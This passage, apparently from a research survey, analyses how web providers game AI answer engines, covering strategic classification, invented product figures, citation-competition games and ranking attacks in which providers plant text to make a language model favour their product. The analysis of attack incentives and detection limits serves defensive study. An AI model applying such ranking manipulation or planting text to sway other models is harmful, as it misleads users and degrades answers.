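Suppose a unit of effort spent studying adds 2 points to both the test mark and the homework mark, a unit spent cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only, and a unit spent copying adds 3 points to the homework mark only. Cheating is the quickest way to raise the test mark, and copying is the quickest way to raise the homework mark. But matching one unit of studying on both marks takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying, or 1.33 units in total. The teacher can therefore induce studying by balancing the two marks. If marks rise in proportion to effort and count equally, a unit of studying adds 4 points to the total, while a unit of cheating or copying adds 3. If only the test counts, a unit of cheating adds 3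 points and a unit of studying adds 2, so the student does better by cheating. Studying is the student's best choice when the test's share of the total weight is between one third and two thirds.

If a unit of studying adds only 1 to each mark, the student can get the same marks with 1/3 of a unit of cheating and 1/3 of a unit of copying. That leaves 1/3 of a unit of effort to spare, so no choice of weights will make this student study.

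The general test uses a number κ for each activity. It is the least total effort, on any mix of activities, that does at least as well on every feature as one unit of the activity in question. It can't be more than 1, because the subject can always leave the effort where it is. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that:

- if κ is below 1, the subject puts no effort into that activity under any monotone rule, which is one that never lowers the score when features rise and always rewards a rise in at least one of them;
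- if κ equals 1, there is a linear rule, a weighted sum of the features with no negative weights, under which spending the whole budget on that activity is an optimal response.

A similar test applies to combinations of activities, so if any monotone rule can induce a given pattern of effort, a linear one can too. But a linear rule doesn't always work, and it may not be the most accurate way to rank people. To choose the right weights, the evaluator also has to know how effort turns into features.

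### Tested and invented figures

Consider an engine that rewards pages for the number of specific figures they contain. For the headphone maker, a figure from a real test, such as battery life measured over twenty runs, costs 4. An invented figure costs 1 and looks the same. If each figure brings exposure worth w, a tested figure earns the maker w − 4 and an invented one earns w − 1, so inventing is better by 3 whatever w is. Giving figures more weight raises w, which only encourages the maker to invent more of them. Lowering w below 1 stops the inventions but doesn't produce any tests.

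A more complicated monotone rule wouldn't help. One unit of effort on testing yields a quarter of a figure, and the maker can get the same quarter with 0.25 units of effort on inventing, so κ is 0.25.

If the engine now checks figures and discards 80% of the invented ones, the maker has to invent five figures for each one that counts. That takes 5 units of effort, more than the 4 needed to test. Replacing one unit of effort on testing would take 1.25 units on inventing, so κ is 1, and the engine can reward each figure that survives the check. The reward has to be worth at least 4 units of effort, or the maker will add no figures.

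Checks also discard some tested figures. Testing is the better choice only if a tested figure is at least four times as likely to survive the check as an invented one. A check that never discards tested figures must therefore catch at least 75% of invented ones, and a check that catches 80% of invented figures can discard at most 20% of tested ones.

Language models make this much harder. A model can produce a plausible figure, and a paragraph to go around it, for almost nothing, but it can't test earbuds on a run. If inventing a figure costs 0.1 instead of 1 and testing still costs 4, a tested figure has to be 40 times as likely to survive as an invented one, and even a check with no false alarms has to catch 97.5% of inventions. Models also make some useful work cheaper, such as analysing test results or clarifying a confusing page. The effect depends on how much they reduce the cost of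 gaming relative to the cost of improving, and for first-hand evidence the gap seems likely to widen.

Engines can detect some low-effort manipulation. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for manipulating rankings by language models, reports that a language model acting as judge can tell clean text from text manipulated by any method that brings a meaningful gain. It also compares filters at a fixed false-alarm rate, and an engine needs that information to calculate the survival ratio. But a judge that detects manipulative wording may miss a false claim about battery life in a plain sentence.

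An engine could also drop the whole page when it finds an invented figure. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study scorers that combine a rule with audits. With linear costs, a subject stops faking a feature when

p × Δ ≥ D

where p is the chance of detection, Δ is the difference between being accepted and being caught, and D is how much the subject saves by faking instead of taking the honest route. In one of their examples, a loan applicant can earn a credential for 0.6 or fake a statement of assets for 0.2, and Δ is 2. With a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 and the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance it costs 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential.

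The same formula applies if the headphone maker needs one figure to win a citation worth 10. Inventing the figure saves 3. If the engine drops the page when it detects the invention, the maker loses 10, so a 30% chance of detection is enough to cancel the saving. If the maker also loses later exposure worth 20, a 10% chance is enough. Lowering the cost of invention matters less here too. When an invented figure costs 0.1, the saving rises only to 3.9, and the required detection rates rise to 39% and 13%. The maker can replace discarded figures with more inventions, but it can't replace a dropped page that way.

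Penalties deter only providers with something to lose. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when some subjects would lose more than others if caught, a uniform audit rate first deters those who would lose the most, and the scorer may do best to tolerate gaming by the rest. On the web, the rest would include the owners of throwaway sites.

Repeated evaluation can also favour testing. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes Harris and colleagues' repeated version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, in which improvements carry over to later rounds and gaming doesn't. The evaluator can then induce a wider range of useful behaviour. A test that takes 4 units of effort and stays useful for five rounds takes less effort overall than a trick that takes 1 unit and needs replacing every round. Repetition probably helps against stylistic tricks that stop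 working when the engine changes, but not against an invented figure that nobody catches.

### What defences cost honest providers

With one subject at each score, Braverman and Garg's example shows what different rules cost the qualified:

| Rule | Expected mistakes | Effort spent by qualified subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Pass mark of 51 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pass mark of 52 | 0 | 1 |
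| Acceptance chance of 1/3 at 49, 2/3 at 50 and 1 from 51 | 0.67 | 0 |

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines social burden as the average cost to qualified subjects of being accepted. The paper proves that if a scorer raises its accuracy above what it would get by ignoring gaming, the social burden rises too. The proof assumes that the rule accepts or rejects outright, that features can't be checked, and that changing them doesn't make anyone better qualified. It doesn't cover a random rule like the one in the table, although under that rule the qualified subject at 50 has a one-in-three chance of rejection.

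Easier gaming increases the burden on qualified subjects. If raising a score takes 1/30 of a unit of effort per point instead of 1/3, the only pass mark that produces no mistakes is 79. Twenty-nine qualified subjects then need a total of 14.5 units to reach it, up from 1. For an engine, a higher pass mark might mean demanding more figures, more supporting links or more mentions on other sites. A small maker with good earbuds would have to supply them to keep its place.

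Milli and colleagues find that the burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap in burden widens as the scorer becomes more accurate. Closing this gap may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) reports a test on income data in which changing a feature was twice as burdensome for African-American subjects as for White subjects. A rule designed to equalise burdens reduced the gap from 2.23 to almost 0, while accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.82. Among web providers, the comparable gap is between a small maker and a brand with a marketing department.

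Up to a point, audits burden honest subjects less than a higher threshold does. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the best audit rate is the lowest one that deters gaming. Above that rate, there are no gamers left to deter, and further audits only flag honest subjects by mistake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that a scorer that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks. An answer engine is in a similar position to that scorer, because wrongly dropping one of several good pages does the engine little harm but may harm the provider a lot.

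Making gaming harder can lower quality. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who choose how much to invest in quality and how much to use tricks such as clickbait headlines. The platform recommends whatever gets the most engagement, but users won't consume content whose tricks outweigh its quality. In equilibrium, content with more tricks also tends to have higher quality, and the researchers found the same pattern in Twitter data. When tricks become harder to use, the average quality of what users consume can fall, apparently because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to compensate. Users may still be better off, since they also face fewer tricks. But this result depends on users noticing the tricks, and readers of an AI answer would seldom notice an invented figure.

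### When a rule changes the data it learns from

Most of the models so far have only one round. In practice, a company retrains its system on new data that the old rule has shaped. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction in which the data change because subjects respond to the rule.

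"Performative Prediction" distinguishes a stable model, which is the best one for the data that results from deploying it, from an optimal model, which has the lowest error once each model's effect on the data is taken into account. In a simple example, a feature x is either 1 or −1, and an outcome occurs with probability 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx, where θ is the weight that the deployed model gives x. A model trained on data from before deployment has θ = 0.2. Repeated retraining after deployment raises θ to 0.24, then 0.248, until it settles at the stable value of 0.25. The optimal weight is higher, at 0.33, because a larger weight makes the outcomes more predictable.

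Retraining is guaranteed to settle only if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change in the model does not change the data too much. Otherwise, it may never settle. The invented-figures example, without checks, violates the condition on the data, because every provider starts inventing figures when the reward for one rises from just below 1 to just above it. Figures then no longer indicate good pages, so an engine that retrains stops rewarding them. Providers stop inventing figures, and those that remain come mostly from providers who test for their own reasons. Figures become informative again, and the cycle can restart.

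*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated half of this loop, with pages that adapt to a ranker that never changes. It used 20 queries in each of six domains, with 5 to 10 pages per query. In each of 20 rounds, a Gemini model ranked the pages, a statistical model found the five features most associated with top ranks, and a GPT model rewrote some of the other pages to match the top-ranked pages on those features. A Claude model judged quality separately.

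In all six domains, closeness to the winning profile became a weaker sign of quality. The rank correlation between the two fell by 0.068 on average, and from 0.202 to 0.095 for general web pages. In three domains, the researchers also ran a control with randomly chosen target features. The correlation in the control fell much less or rose slightly, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the change. The correlations were weak to begin with, though, and the pages didn't generally get worse. The rewriting model was told to preserve facts, so the simulation shows how a signal can become less informative even without invented claims.

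### How well the theory fits answer engines

In the original model the rule is published, but answer engines don't publish theirs. Even an engine's own developers couldn't write the rule out in full, because part of it is the behaviour of a language model. Hardt and colleagues point out that secrecy is a weak defence, since outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. Secrecy can also make the scorer less accurate. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the extra error a scorer makes when subjects have to guess its rule.

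In the earlier example, suppose the pass mark is 52 but subjects believe it is 51. The subject at 50 moves up to 51, the subject at 51 stays there, and the scorer rejects both, although both are qualified and would have passed if the rule had been published. In other cases, hiding the rule can reduce the scorer's errors. Ghalme and colleagues found in loan data that hiding the rule can disproportionately hurt applicants with few social connections. A small maker that can't afford to send an engine thousands of trial queries may be at a similar disadvantage.

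Engines are also random, since they can cite different pages when someone repeats a question. The random rule in the table deters gaming because the chance of acceptance rises too slowly to justify the effort of gaining another point. If gaming takes a tenth of the effort, the chance has to rise a tenth as fast, and the expected number of mistakes goes up from 0.67 to 7.5. The scorer also has to commit to the random rule. Once nobody games, it would do better with a plain pass mark of 50, and subjects who expect it to switch will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg find that noise in the features can sometimes improve accuracy without such a commitment. But an engine's randomness comes from its model and search system, and there is no particular reason to think it would deter gaming.

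An answer engine cites only a few pages, so providers compete for places in a way that loan applicants don't when a lender can approve every good one. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) studies this kind of competition in university admissions with a fixed number of places. If effort is equally hard for all applicants, their chances of admission in equilibrium are the same as if nobody had made any effort, so the effort is wasted as far as admission goes. Making admission more random reduces the pressure on applicants, but the school then admits a weaker class. If effort is easier for some than for others, the order can change, and a provider with cheap rewriting tools can overtake a better one. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) allows one subject's manipulation to affect the others, and shows that under certain assumptions there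 is exactly one equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

*Two Tickets Are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) adapts strategic classification to job applicants who use language models, where some applicants have better tools than others. In its two-ticket scheme, the hiring algorithm applies its own additional rewrite to every résumé. An engine could similarly reword every candidate page before comparing them. Providers would then gain less from paying for polished writing, but the rewording wouldn't remove invented figures.

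Most of these models also assume that the scorer can learn the truth about some subjects, as a lender eventually learns who repaid. An engine can rarely verify whether a page was right, so it lacks the labelled examples that Hardt and colleagues' method needs. It can compare a page's claims with other pages, but a first-hand test often produces a figure that no other page contains. If the engine discards 80% of all uncorroborated figures, tested and invented alike, the effective cost rises to 5 for an invented figure and 20 for a tested one, so inventing still costs a quarter as much as testing.

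## Models of providers competing for citations

When the headphone maker rewrites its page and wins a citation, another page usually loses one, and that page's owner can rewrite in response. Game theorists have studied whether this competition ever reaches a stable state, first for ranked search results and more recently for generated answers. Whether it does depends heavily on how the engine divides credit among the pages.

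### Two pages and one query

*The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) models pages and the query as points in space, where pages closer to the query are more relevant. Search systems do something similar when they convert text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Each provider has an original page, the one it would publish if it didn't care about search. Its payoff is its share of the credit minus a penalty for moving away from that page.

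Suppose the space is a line, the maker's page and a rival brand's page both start at 0, and the query is at 1. The total credit is worth 1, and moving a page to x reduces its owner's payoff by x². The engine gives all the credit to the page closer to the query, or splits it if the pages tie.

If both move in steps of 0.2, the maker first goes to 0.2 and earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The rival now earns nothing, so it goes to 0.4 and earns 0.84. The maker goes to 0.6 and earns 0.64, and the rival goes to 0.8 and earns 0.36. The maker would earn nothing by going to 1, so it returns to 0. The rival no longer needs to be so close to the query, so it drops back to 0.2. The maker then moves past it to 0.4, and the cycle restarts.

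Even if owners can take smaller steps, this game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody chooses at random. If one page is closer to the query, its owner can move it part of the way back towards the other page, keep all the credit and save effort. If the pages are equally close but short of the query, either owner can move slightly ahead and double its credit with almost no extra effort. If both pages are at the query, each owner spends 1 unit of effort for half the credit and would rather return to 0.

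The cycle depends on the cost of rewriting. If moving a page all the way to the query cost 0.5 or less, half the credit would cover that cost, and both pages could stay there. Language models make rewriting cheaper, so they might end the cycle in this contest.

In simulations with two providers and random starting points, Madmon and colleagues found that most contests under this winner-takes-all rule never settled. Nearly all the others settled in the first round, because the provider farther from the query couldn't overtake its rival in a single step.

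They propose a linear rule that responds to relevance more gently. Each of n providers gets an equal share, 1/n, plus or minus an adjustment for relative closeness. Relative closeness is the average squared distance of the other pages from the query, minus the provider's own squared distance. With two providers and a slope of one half, the steepest possible, the maker's payoff at x against a rival at y is

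u = 1/2 + 1/2·[(1 − y)² − (1 − x)²] − x²

The rival's position changes this payoff but not which x is best. As a provider moves towards the query, its credit grows at a rate of 1 − x and its cost at a rate of 2x. These rates are equal at x = 1/3, so each provider does best there whatever the other does. When both choose it, each earns 1/2 − 1/9 = 7/18, or about 0.39.

Both providers would earn 0.5 if they stayed at 0, so the competition hurts them, as it did in the game with five rewrites. But here readers benefit, because the pages are now closer to the query.

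The linear rule becomes weaker as the number of providers, n, grows, because some shares could fall below zero if the slope exceeded 1/n. With ten providers in the same situation, each would move only to 1/11.

### Potential games

Madmon and colleagues prove that contests under the linear rule always settle, by showing that the rule creates a potential game. In a potential game there is one function, called the potential, that tracks everyone's incentives. Whenever a single provider changes its page, the potential changes by exactly as much as that provider's payoff. In the example, the potential is

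φ = −½(1 − x)² − x² − ½(1 − y)² − y²

With both pages at 0, φ is −1. When the maker moves to 1/3, its payoff rises by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3, and φ also rises by 1/6. When the rival follows, its payoff rises by 1/6, from 2/9 to 7/18, and φ reaches its maximum of −2/3.

In better-response dynamics, one provider at a time makes any change that raises its own payoff. In a potential game, this process must stop if providers ignore gains below some small amount, because each change then raises φ by at least that amount and φ has a maximum. The providers don't have to find their best change or move in a fixed order, which is useful when an engine's designers can't predict how providers will rewrite their pages.

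### A rule between the two

The softmax rule gives each page a weight of e^(−βd), where d is its squared distance from the query, and divides the credit in proportion to the weights. All pages get nearly equal shares when β is close to 0, and the closest page gets almost everything when β is very large. In the two-page example, the only position where both pages could settle is x = β/(β + 4).

| Rule | Position of the pages | Each provider's payoff | Relevance of the credited page |
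|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | cycles between 0 and 0.8 | 0.26 on average | 0.75 on average |
| Linear, slope ½ | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Relevance is 1 minus the squared distance from the query. The winner-takes-all figures are averages over one cycle with steps of 0.2. A sharper softmax brings the pages closer to the query but leaves the providers worse off. With β = 5, readers do slightly better than under winner-takes-all because the pages never move back towards 0.

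With β = 10, the only candidate for a pure equilibrium has both pages at 0.71, where each provider would give up 0.51 for half the credit. Either provider would do better by moving to 0, so again there is none.

Madmon and colleagues prove that softmax doesn't create a potential game, and neither does any other rule that divides credit in proportion to a weight based on distance, unless it gives every provider an equal share. They also give an example with β = 5 in which four profitable changes lead back to the starting point. Such cycles seem rare, though. All their softmax simulations converged, including those with β set to 5 and 10, where users were better off than under winner-takes-all.

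### When the pages shape the answer

In the model of ranked search, the query is fixed and providers change their pages to get closer to it. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, by Dekel, Madmon, Tennenholtz and Kurland, adapts the model to answer engines. Providers get credit when their pages are close to the answer, and those pages also help determine the answer.

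The payoff of provider i is

uᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ·d(xᵢ, xᵢ⁰)

Here rᵢ is its citation share, xᵢ is its current page, xᵢ⁰ is its original page, λᵢ is the cost of moving away from the original, and d is squared distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The engine's answer y is a weighted average:

y = α·(average of the k pages closest to the question) + (1 − α)·z

The point z is the answer the language model would generate without sources, and α is the weight on the sources. For example, if z is 0.9, α is ½, and the engine uses two pages at 0.2 and 0.4, the pages average 0.3 and the answer is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.6. Researchers in information retrieval have long used averages of relevant documents to approximate what a user needs, and an average is simple enough for proofs, though a language model doesn't write answers by averaging.

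The attribution rules are the same as before, except that they use each page's distance from the answer, dᵢ, instead of its distance from the question:

- winner takes all gives all the credit to the closest page, or splits it among tied pages;
- softmax sets rᵢ = e^(−βdᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−βdⱼ);
- the linear rule sets rᵢ = 1/n + m·(average distance of the other pages − dᵢ), where m is at most 1/n.

When α = 1, competition requires at least three providers. With only two, the answer is always halfway between their pages, so they split the credit whatever they do.

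Suppose three providers each have λ = 1 and an original page at 0.5, and their current pages are at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The answer is the average, 0.6, so the second provider gets all the credit. If the first then moves to 0.65, halfway between the other two, the average also becomes 0.65, and the first gets all the credit while incurring a penalty of only 0.15² ≈ 0.02. The second can do the same by moving to 0.675, then the third by moving to 0.6625, and so on without end. After ten moves, the three pages are within 0.0002 of one another, but each further move still wins nearly all the credit for the provider that makes it.

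Other cases under winner-takes-all have no pure equilibrium at all. Softmax can also produce endless cycles when β is large enough.

### Why every page has to enter the answer

Of the three rules, only the linear one guarantees convergence, and only if the engine uses every provider's page in the answer (k = n). Dekel and colleagues prove this with the potential

Ψ = −(1 − α)·m·Σ d(xᵢ, z) − [α·m·(n − 2) / (n(n − 1))]·Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σ λᵢ·d(xᵢ, xᵢ⁰)

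where the middle sum runs over all pairs of pages. The three terms draw each page towards the model's prior knowledge, towards the other pages and towards its own original. The question itself doesn't appear. If the model's prior knowledge is good, z is close to the question and draws the pages in the right direction. If α is 1, only the other two terms remain, and the providers settle on pages that resemble one another whether or not they address the question.

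The proof fails when the engine uses only some of the pages. Changing a page that the engine uses shifts the answer, and so changes how close every other page is to the answer, while changing an unused page leaves the answer as it was. A potential function can exist only if any two providers' changes affect each other's incentives in the same way, but these effects have opposite signs when the engine uses one provider's page and not the other's.

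In one counterexample, the question is at 0.5, rewriting costs almost nothing, and the engine uses the two closest of three pages. These are at 0.4 and 0.8, which puts the answer at 0.6, so the third provider gains by moving from 0 to 1. The provider at 0.8 then gains by moving to 0.2, and the one at 0.4 gains by joining it there. The answer is now at 0.2, so the third provider gains by moving back to 0. Four more profitable moves restore the original positions.

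On the open web, an engine has to leave out most of the pages on any subject, so the guarantee suits a specialist service with a small, fixed set of sources much better than it suits general web search.

An engine might also want varied sources, but rewarding variety can cause instability too. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) analyses two standard ways of making ranked results more varied. One penalises pages that repeat what higher-ranked pages cover, and the other favours pages on neglected aspects of the query, such as price or colour for a phone. Neither guarantees an equilibrium, but the paper also constructs rankings that reward variety and do have one.

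### Which rule serves users best

Dekel and colleagues simulated these contests with five providers and based their estimates on 500 runs. They drew questions and original pages at random from a two-dimensional space and set λ to 0.5 and β to 1. In each round, one provider that could gain from a change took the best step from a fixed set. A run counted as converged if, within 1,000 rounds, it reached a point where no provider could gain more than a millionth.

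When all five pages entered the answer, every run converged under the linear and softmax rules, and runs converged faster under softmax. Almost no run converged under winner-takes-all. When the engine used fewer pages, some runs failed to converge under the linear and softmax rules as well.

The researchers measured user welfare by how close the answer is to the question and how close the credited pages are to the answer. Winner-takes-all generally did better on both measures than the other rules, even though it never settled. Providers have to move a long way to get any credit under this rule, which benefits users but leaves providers with much lower payoffs. However, when α was 1 and all five pages entered the answer, winner-takes-all produced less relevant answers than the other two rules.

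Different values of β may explain why this result differs from the earlier study of ranked search, in which users did better with a stable softmax rule. That study found an advantage only for sharp versions of the rule, with β at 5 or 10. In the 2026 simulations β never exceeded 2, and winner-takes-all may have done better simply because the alternatives gave providers little reason to move. The two-page example shows the same pattern, since winner-takes-all does better than softmax at β = 1 and worse at β = 5. Nobody seems to have compared the rules at these higher values of β for generated answers.

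Giving the sources more weight made the answers less relevant to the question but brought the credited pages closer to the answers. It also raised provider welfare under the linear and softmax rules, because providers rewrote less. Using more pages had broadly similar effects, although answers improved when the engine used two pages instead of one.

Winner-takes-all was generally best when provider welfare counted for little, the linear rule when the weights were more balanced, and softmax when provider welfare counted for a lot. The rules ranked in the same order on each measure with three to ten providers. The differences between them shrank in spaces with more dimensions, and real embeddings often have hundreds, but the shrinkage may be a side effect of how the model scales distance.

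### Ranking attacks as a repeated game

In these models, providers stop rewriting only when it no longer benefits them in the current round. Providers might also hold back because they expect rivals to retaliate. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) studies this possibility for ranking attacks, in which a provider plants text that makes the language model favour its product.

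Two equal providers share a market worth 1 in every round, and each decides whether to attack. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one attack succeeds, that provider takes the whole market. If both succeed, the answers get worse, users lose trust, and the two providers share a market worth only b, which is less than 1. Otherwise they split the full market equally. On average, a provider earns:

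- 1/2 if neither attacks;
- 1/2 + p/2 − c if it attacks alone;
- (1 − p)/2 if only the other attacks;
- 1/2 − (1 − b)p²/2 − c if both attack.

If attacks require few enough resources, the two providers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does, but both are worse off when both attack than when neither does.

Repetition can change this. Let δ be the value of income in the next round relative to income now, so that a patient provider has a δ close to 1. Suppose each provider holds back until the other attacks, and then attacks in every round from then on. Both will hold back if

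δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − b)p²)

Restraint is easier to sustain when attacks cost more, when providers are more patient, when mutual attacks do more damage and when the threatened retaliation is permanent. With p = 0.9, c = 0.04 and b = 0.4, δ has to be at least 0.59 if retaliation is permanent, and at least 0.91 if the other provider retaliates only once and then forgives.

Hu finds that making attacks less likely to succeed can encourage them. In the table, c and b stay the same and δ is 0.6.

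| Chance that an attack succeeds | Gain in the first round | Later losses, discounted | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.42 | hold back |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.17 | attack |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.08 | hold back |

An engine that cuts the success rate of attacks from 90% to 50% roughly halves the gain from attacking first. But the damage from mutual attacks occurs only if both succeed, and the chance of that falls from 81% to 25%. The threat of retaliation therefore deters providers much less, and they start to attack. They stop again only if the engine's defence is much stronger.

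A defence that caps the success rate of attacks may also achieve nothing. In this example, attacks are most tempting at a success rate of about 56%, so a cap of 60% doesn't reduce the temptation if providers can choose weaker attacks at the same cost. If very weak attacks cost almost nothing, some may be worthwhile even under a cap close to zero.

Hu suggests designing engines so that mutual attacks hurt the attackers more. If the damage comes from worse answers, it also harms users whenever the deterrent fails. Hu also proposes demoting or removing the pages involved, which harms users less but requires the engine to detect the attacks first.

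How realistic the example is depends a lot on c. Hu cites experiments in which running an attack cost between $15 and $450. If a set of queries earns a provider between $1,000 and $100,000 per round, c could be anywhere from 0.00015 to 0.45.

Restraint also depends on the provider most tempted to attack, which may be the one with the best attack, the lowest cost or the least patience. Throwaway sites have a discount factor δ close to 0, and penalties don't deter them either.

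More providers would probably make restraint much harder. Suppose five equal providers share the market, and its value falls only if all five attacks succeed. At a success rate of 90%, a provider that attacks alone gains 0.68 in the first round, because a successful attacker takes its four rivals' shares. Mutual attacks lower each provider's payoff by only 0.11 a round, so δ has to be at least 0.86 instead of 0.59. Hu reports that restraint gets easier as the number of attackers grows, but the formulas behind this result overcount. When two providers both attack, the chance of being the only one to succeed is worth 2p(1 − p) in these formulas, but p(1 − p) in the basic model.

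Finally, Hu assumes that each provider can see after every round whether the other attacked. Hu calls this the best case for restraint, because real providers see only rankings, citations and traffic. Citations also vary at random, so a provider often couldn't tell a rival's attack from bad luck. A later section covers an experiment that measures this kind of dilemma on live engines.

### Points in space, known rules and a single query

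Except for Hu's, these models represent pages as points and relevance as distance, so they don't account for whether a page's claims are true. Adding a real test on runners would move the maker's page to about the same place as adding an invented one. The measured gains in user welfare are therefore gains in relevance, and they could come entirely from gaming.

Averaging also leaves out providers' competition to be the source the engine chooses. If one page gives a battery life of six hours and another gives ten, the average is eight, which neither page supports. A real engine would have to choose one figure or report both.

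The instability of winner-takes-all also depends on providers being able to edge ahead by tiny amounts. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) models providers who choose from a finite list of topics and have a fixed quality on each. The engine shows only the best page on a topic, but better-response dynamics always converge. In one example, two providers are equally good on a topic that attracts 30% of users, so each gets 15%. One of them is much better than the other on a topic that attracts 50%, so it switches to that topic. The other then gets the whole 30%, and neither can gain by switching again.

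Choosing what to write about may well resemble this model, while rewording a page resembles the continuous one. If so, providers could settle on their subjects but keep rewording their pages.

Most of the proofs also assume that providers know how the engine scores pages. Reinman and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and compare it to attacks by someone with full access to the ranking system. They accept it to separate the effect of the ranking method from that of providers' mistaken beliefs. Chen and Koudas found that visibility in practice depends on retrieval and model knowledge that publishers can't observe and that change from week to week. A provider without this information may make changes that lower its payoff, which a proof about better-response dynamics doesn't cover. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether less-informed providers would make the outcome more stable.

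*On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2024) models pages that compete for many queries at once, as real pages do. It assumes that providers learn well enough that, over time, their average payoff is at least about what the best single page would have earned in hindsight. The average of the providers' positions then approaches an equilibrium if the engine divides credit in proportion to a weight that falls with distance, either linearly or at an increasing rate. The softmax weight doesn't meet this condition because it falls at a decreasing rate. Individual pages could keep changing, since the result concerns only averages.

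The set of providers is fixed in all these models. A later section covers whether providers enter, leave or invest in better work. The engine's rule is also fixed, except in the model by Xu and colleagues, where the engine can adapt. Their analysis shows that stability can be a poor goal. Once the engine has eased its penalty to spare good pages, the model can reach a point where providers gain nothing from improving their pages and further rewriting leaves users no better off.

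## A scoring rule that rewards truthful sources without payment

The models in the previous section reward a page for being close to a question or an answer, whether or not its claims are true. To reward truth, an engine needs another method, because it usually can't check the claims itself. Peer prediction scores each person's report by comparing it with other people's reports on the same subject. Researchers developed it for surveys, ratings and student grading, where good scores earn money or points. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) adapted it to answer engines in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*. Unlike a truthful auction, their method needs no payments, because the reward for a good score is a place in the answer.

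### Why plain agreement fails

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) consider online workers who judge, for example, whether images are clean or objectionable. Looking carefully takes effort, and the company that hires the workers can't check every judgement. It could pay two workers a bonus whenever they agree.

Suppose half of the images are objectionable and a careful worker labels 80% of them correctly. Two careful workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Two workers who call every image clean without looking agree 100% of the time, so a bonus for agreement encourages workers to stop looking.

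The remedy is to also compare workers' labels across different images. Two careful workers' labels for unrelated images match only by chance, which here is 50% of the time. Careful workers therefore agree 18 percentage points more often on the same image than on different ones. Workers who call everything clean agree 100% of the time in both cases, so their difference is 0. For workers who label at random, the difference also averages 0.

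Dasgupta and Ghosh pay workers in proportion to this difference. They prove that careful, honest labelling by everyone is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays the workers more.

Questions with more than two possible answers are harder to score. If two graders mark essays from 1 to 5, a 1 and a 2 are close but don't count as agreement. The graders could score higher by both reporting 1 whenever they think an essay deserves a 1 or a 2. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) removes this incentive by counting two different answers as a match if one makes the other more likely. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) points out that the designer then has to know which pairs of answers are related this way.

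Shnayder and colleagues distinguish two guarantees:

- A mechanism is informed truthful if no combination of strategies gives a higher expected score than honesty by everyone, and any combination in which someone ignores the evidence gives a lower one.
- It is strongly truthful if honesty by everyone beats every other combination, apart from harmless ones in which everyone swaps the labels in the same way.

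People may not respond as the proofs predict. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants told the truth more often for a fixed payment than under peer prediction. The task took little effort, though, and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium.

### From labels to web pages

Jiang and colleagues call their method Truthful Text Summarization (TTS). To judge the headphone maker's page, an engine would take these steps:

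1. A language model drafts an answer from all the retrieved pages except the maker's.
2. The model splits the draft into short factual claims, such as "these earbuds last eight hours on a charge".
3. For each claim, the model records whether each page supports it, contradicts it or takes no stance.
4. The engine scores the maker's page by comparing its stances with those of the other pages.

The engine does the same for every page, drops the pages that score below a threshold, and has the model write the final answer from the rest.

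The first step leaves out the maker's page so that the maker can't choose the claims the engine uses to judge that page. To save computation, the engine can split the pages at random into two groups and judge the pages in each group on claims from the other group, which takes only two drafts.

For page i, another page j and claim k, the score is

σ = S(rᵢₖ, rⱼₖ) − S(rᵢₗ, rⱼₘ)

Here r is a page's stance, and l and m are two other claims. S is 1 if both pages support their claims or both contradict them, and 0 otherwise, including when either page is silent. The first term measures agreement on the same claim, and the second on unrelated claims. The page's score wᵢ is the average over all claims and all other pages.

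Its expected value is the average, again over claims and other pages, of

2π(1 − π) · αᵢ · αⱼ · ηᵢ · ηⱼ

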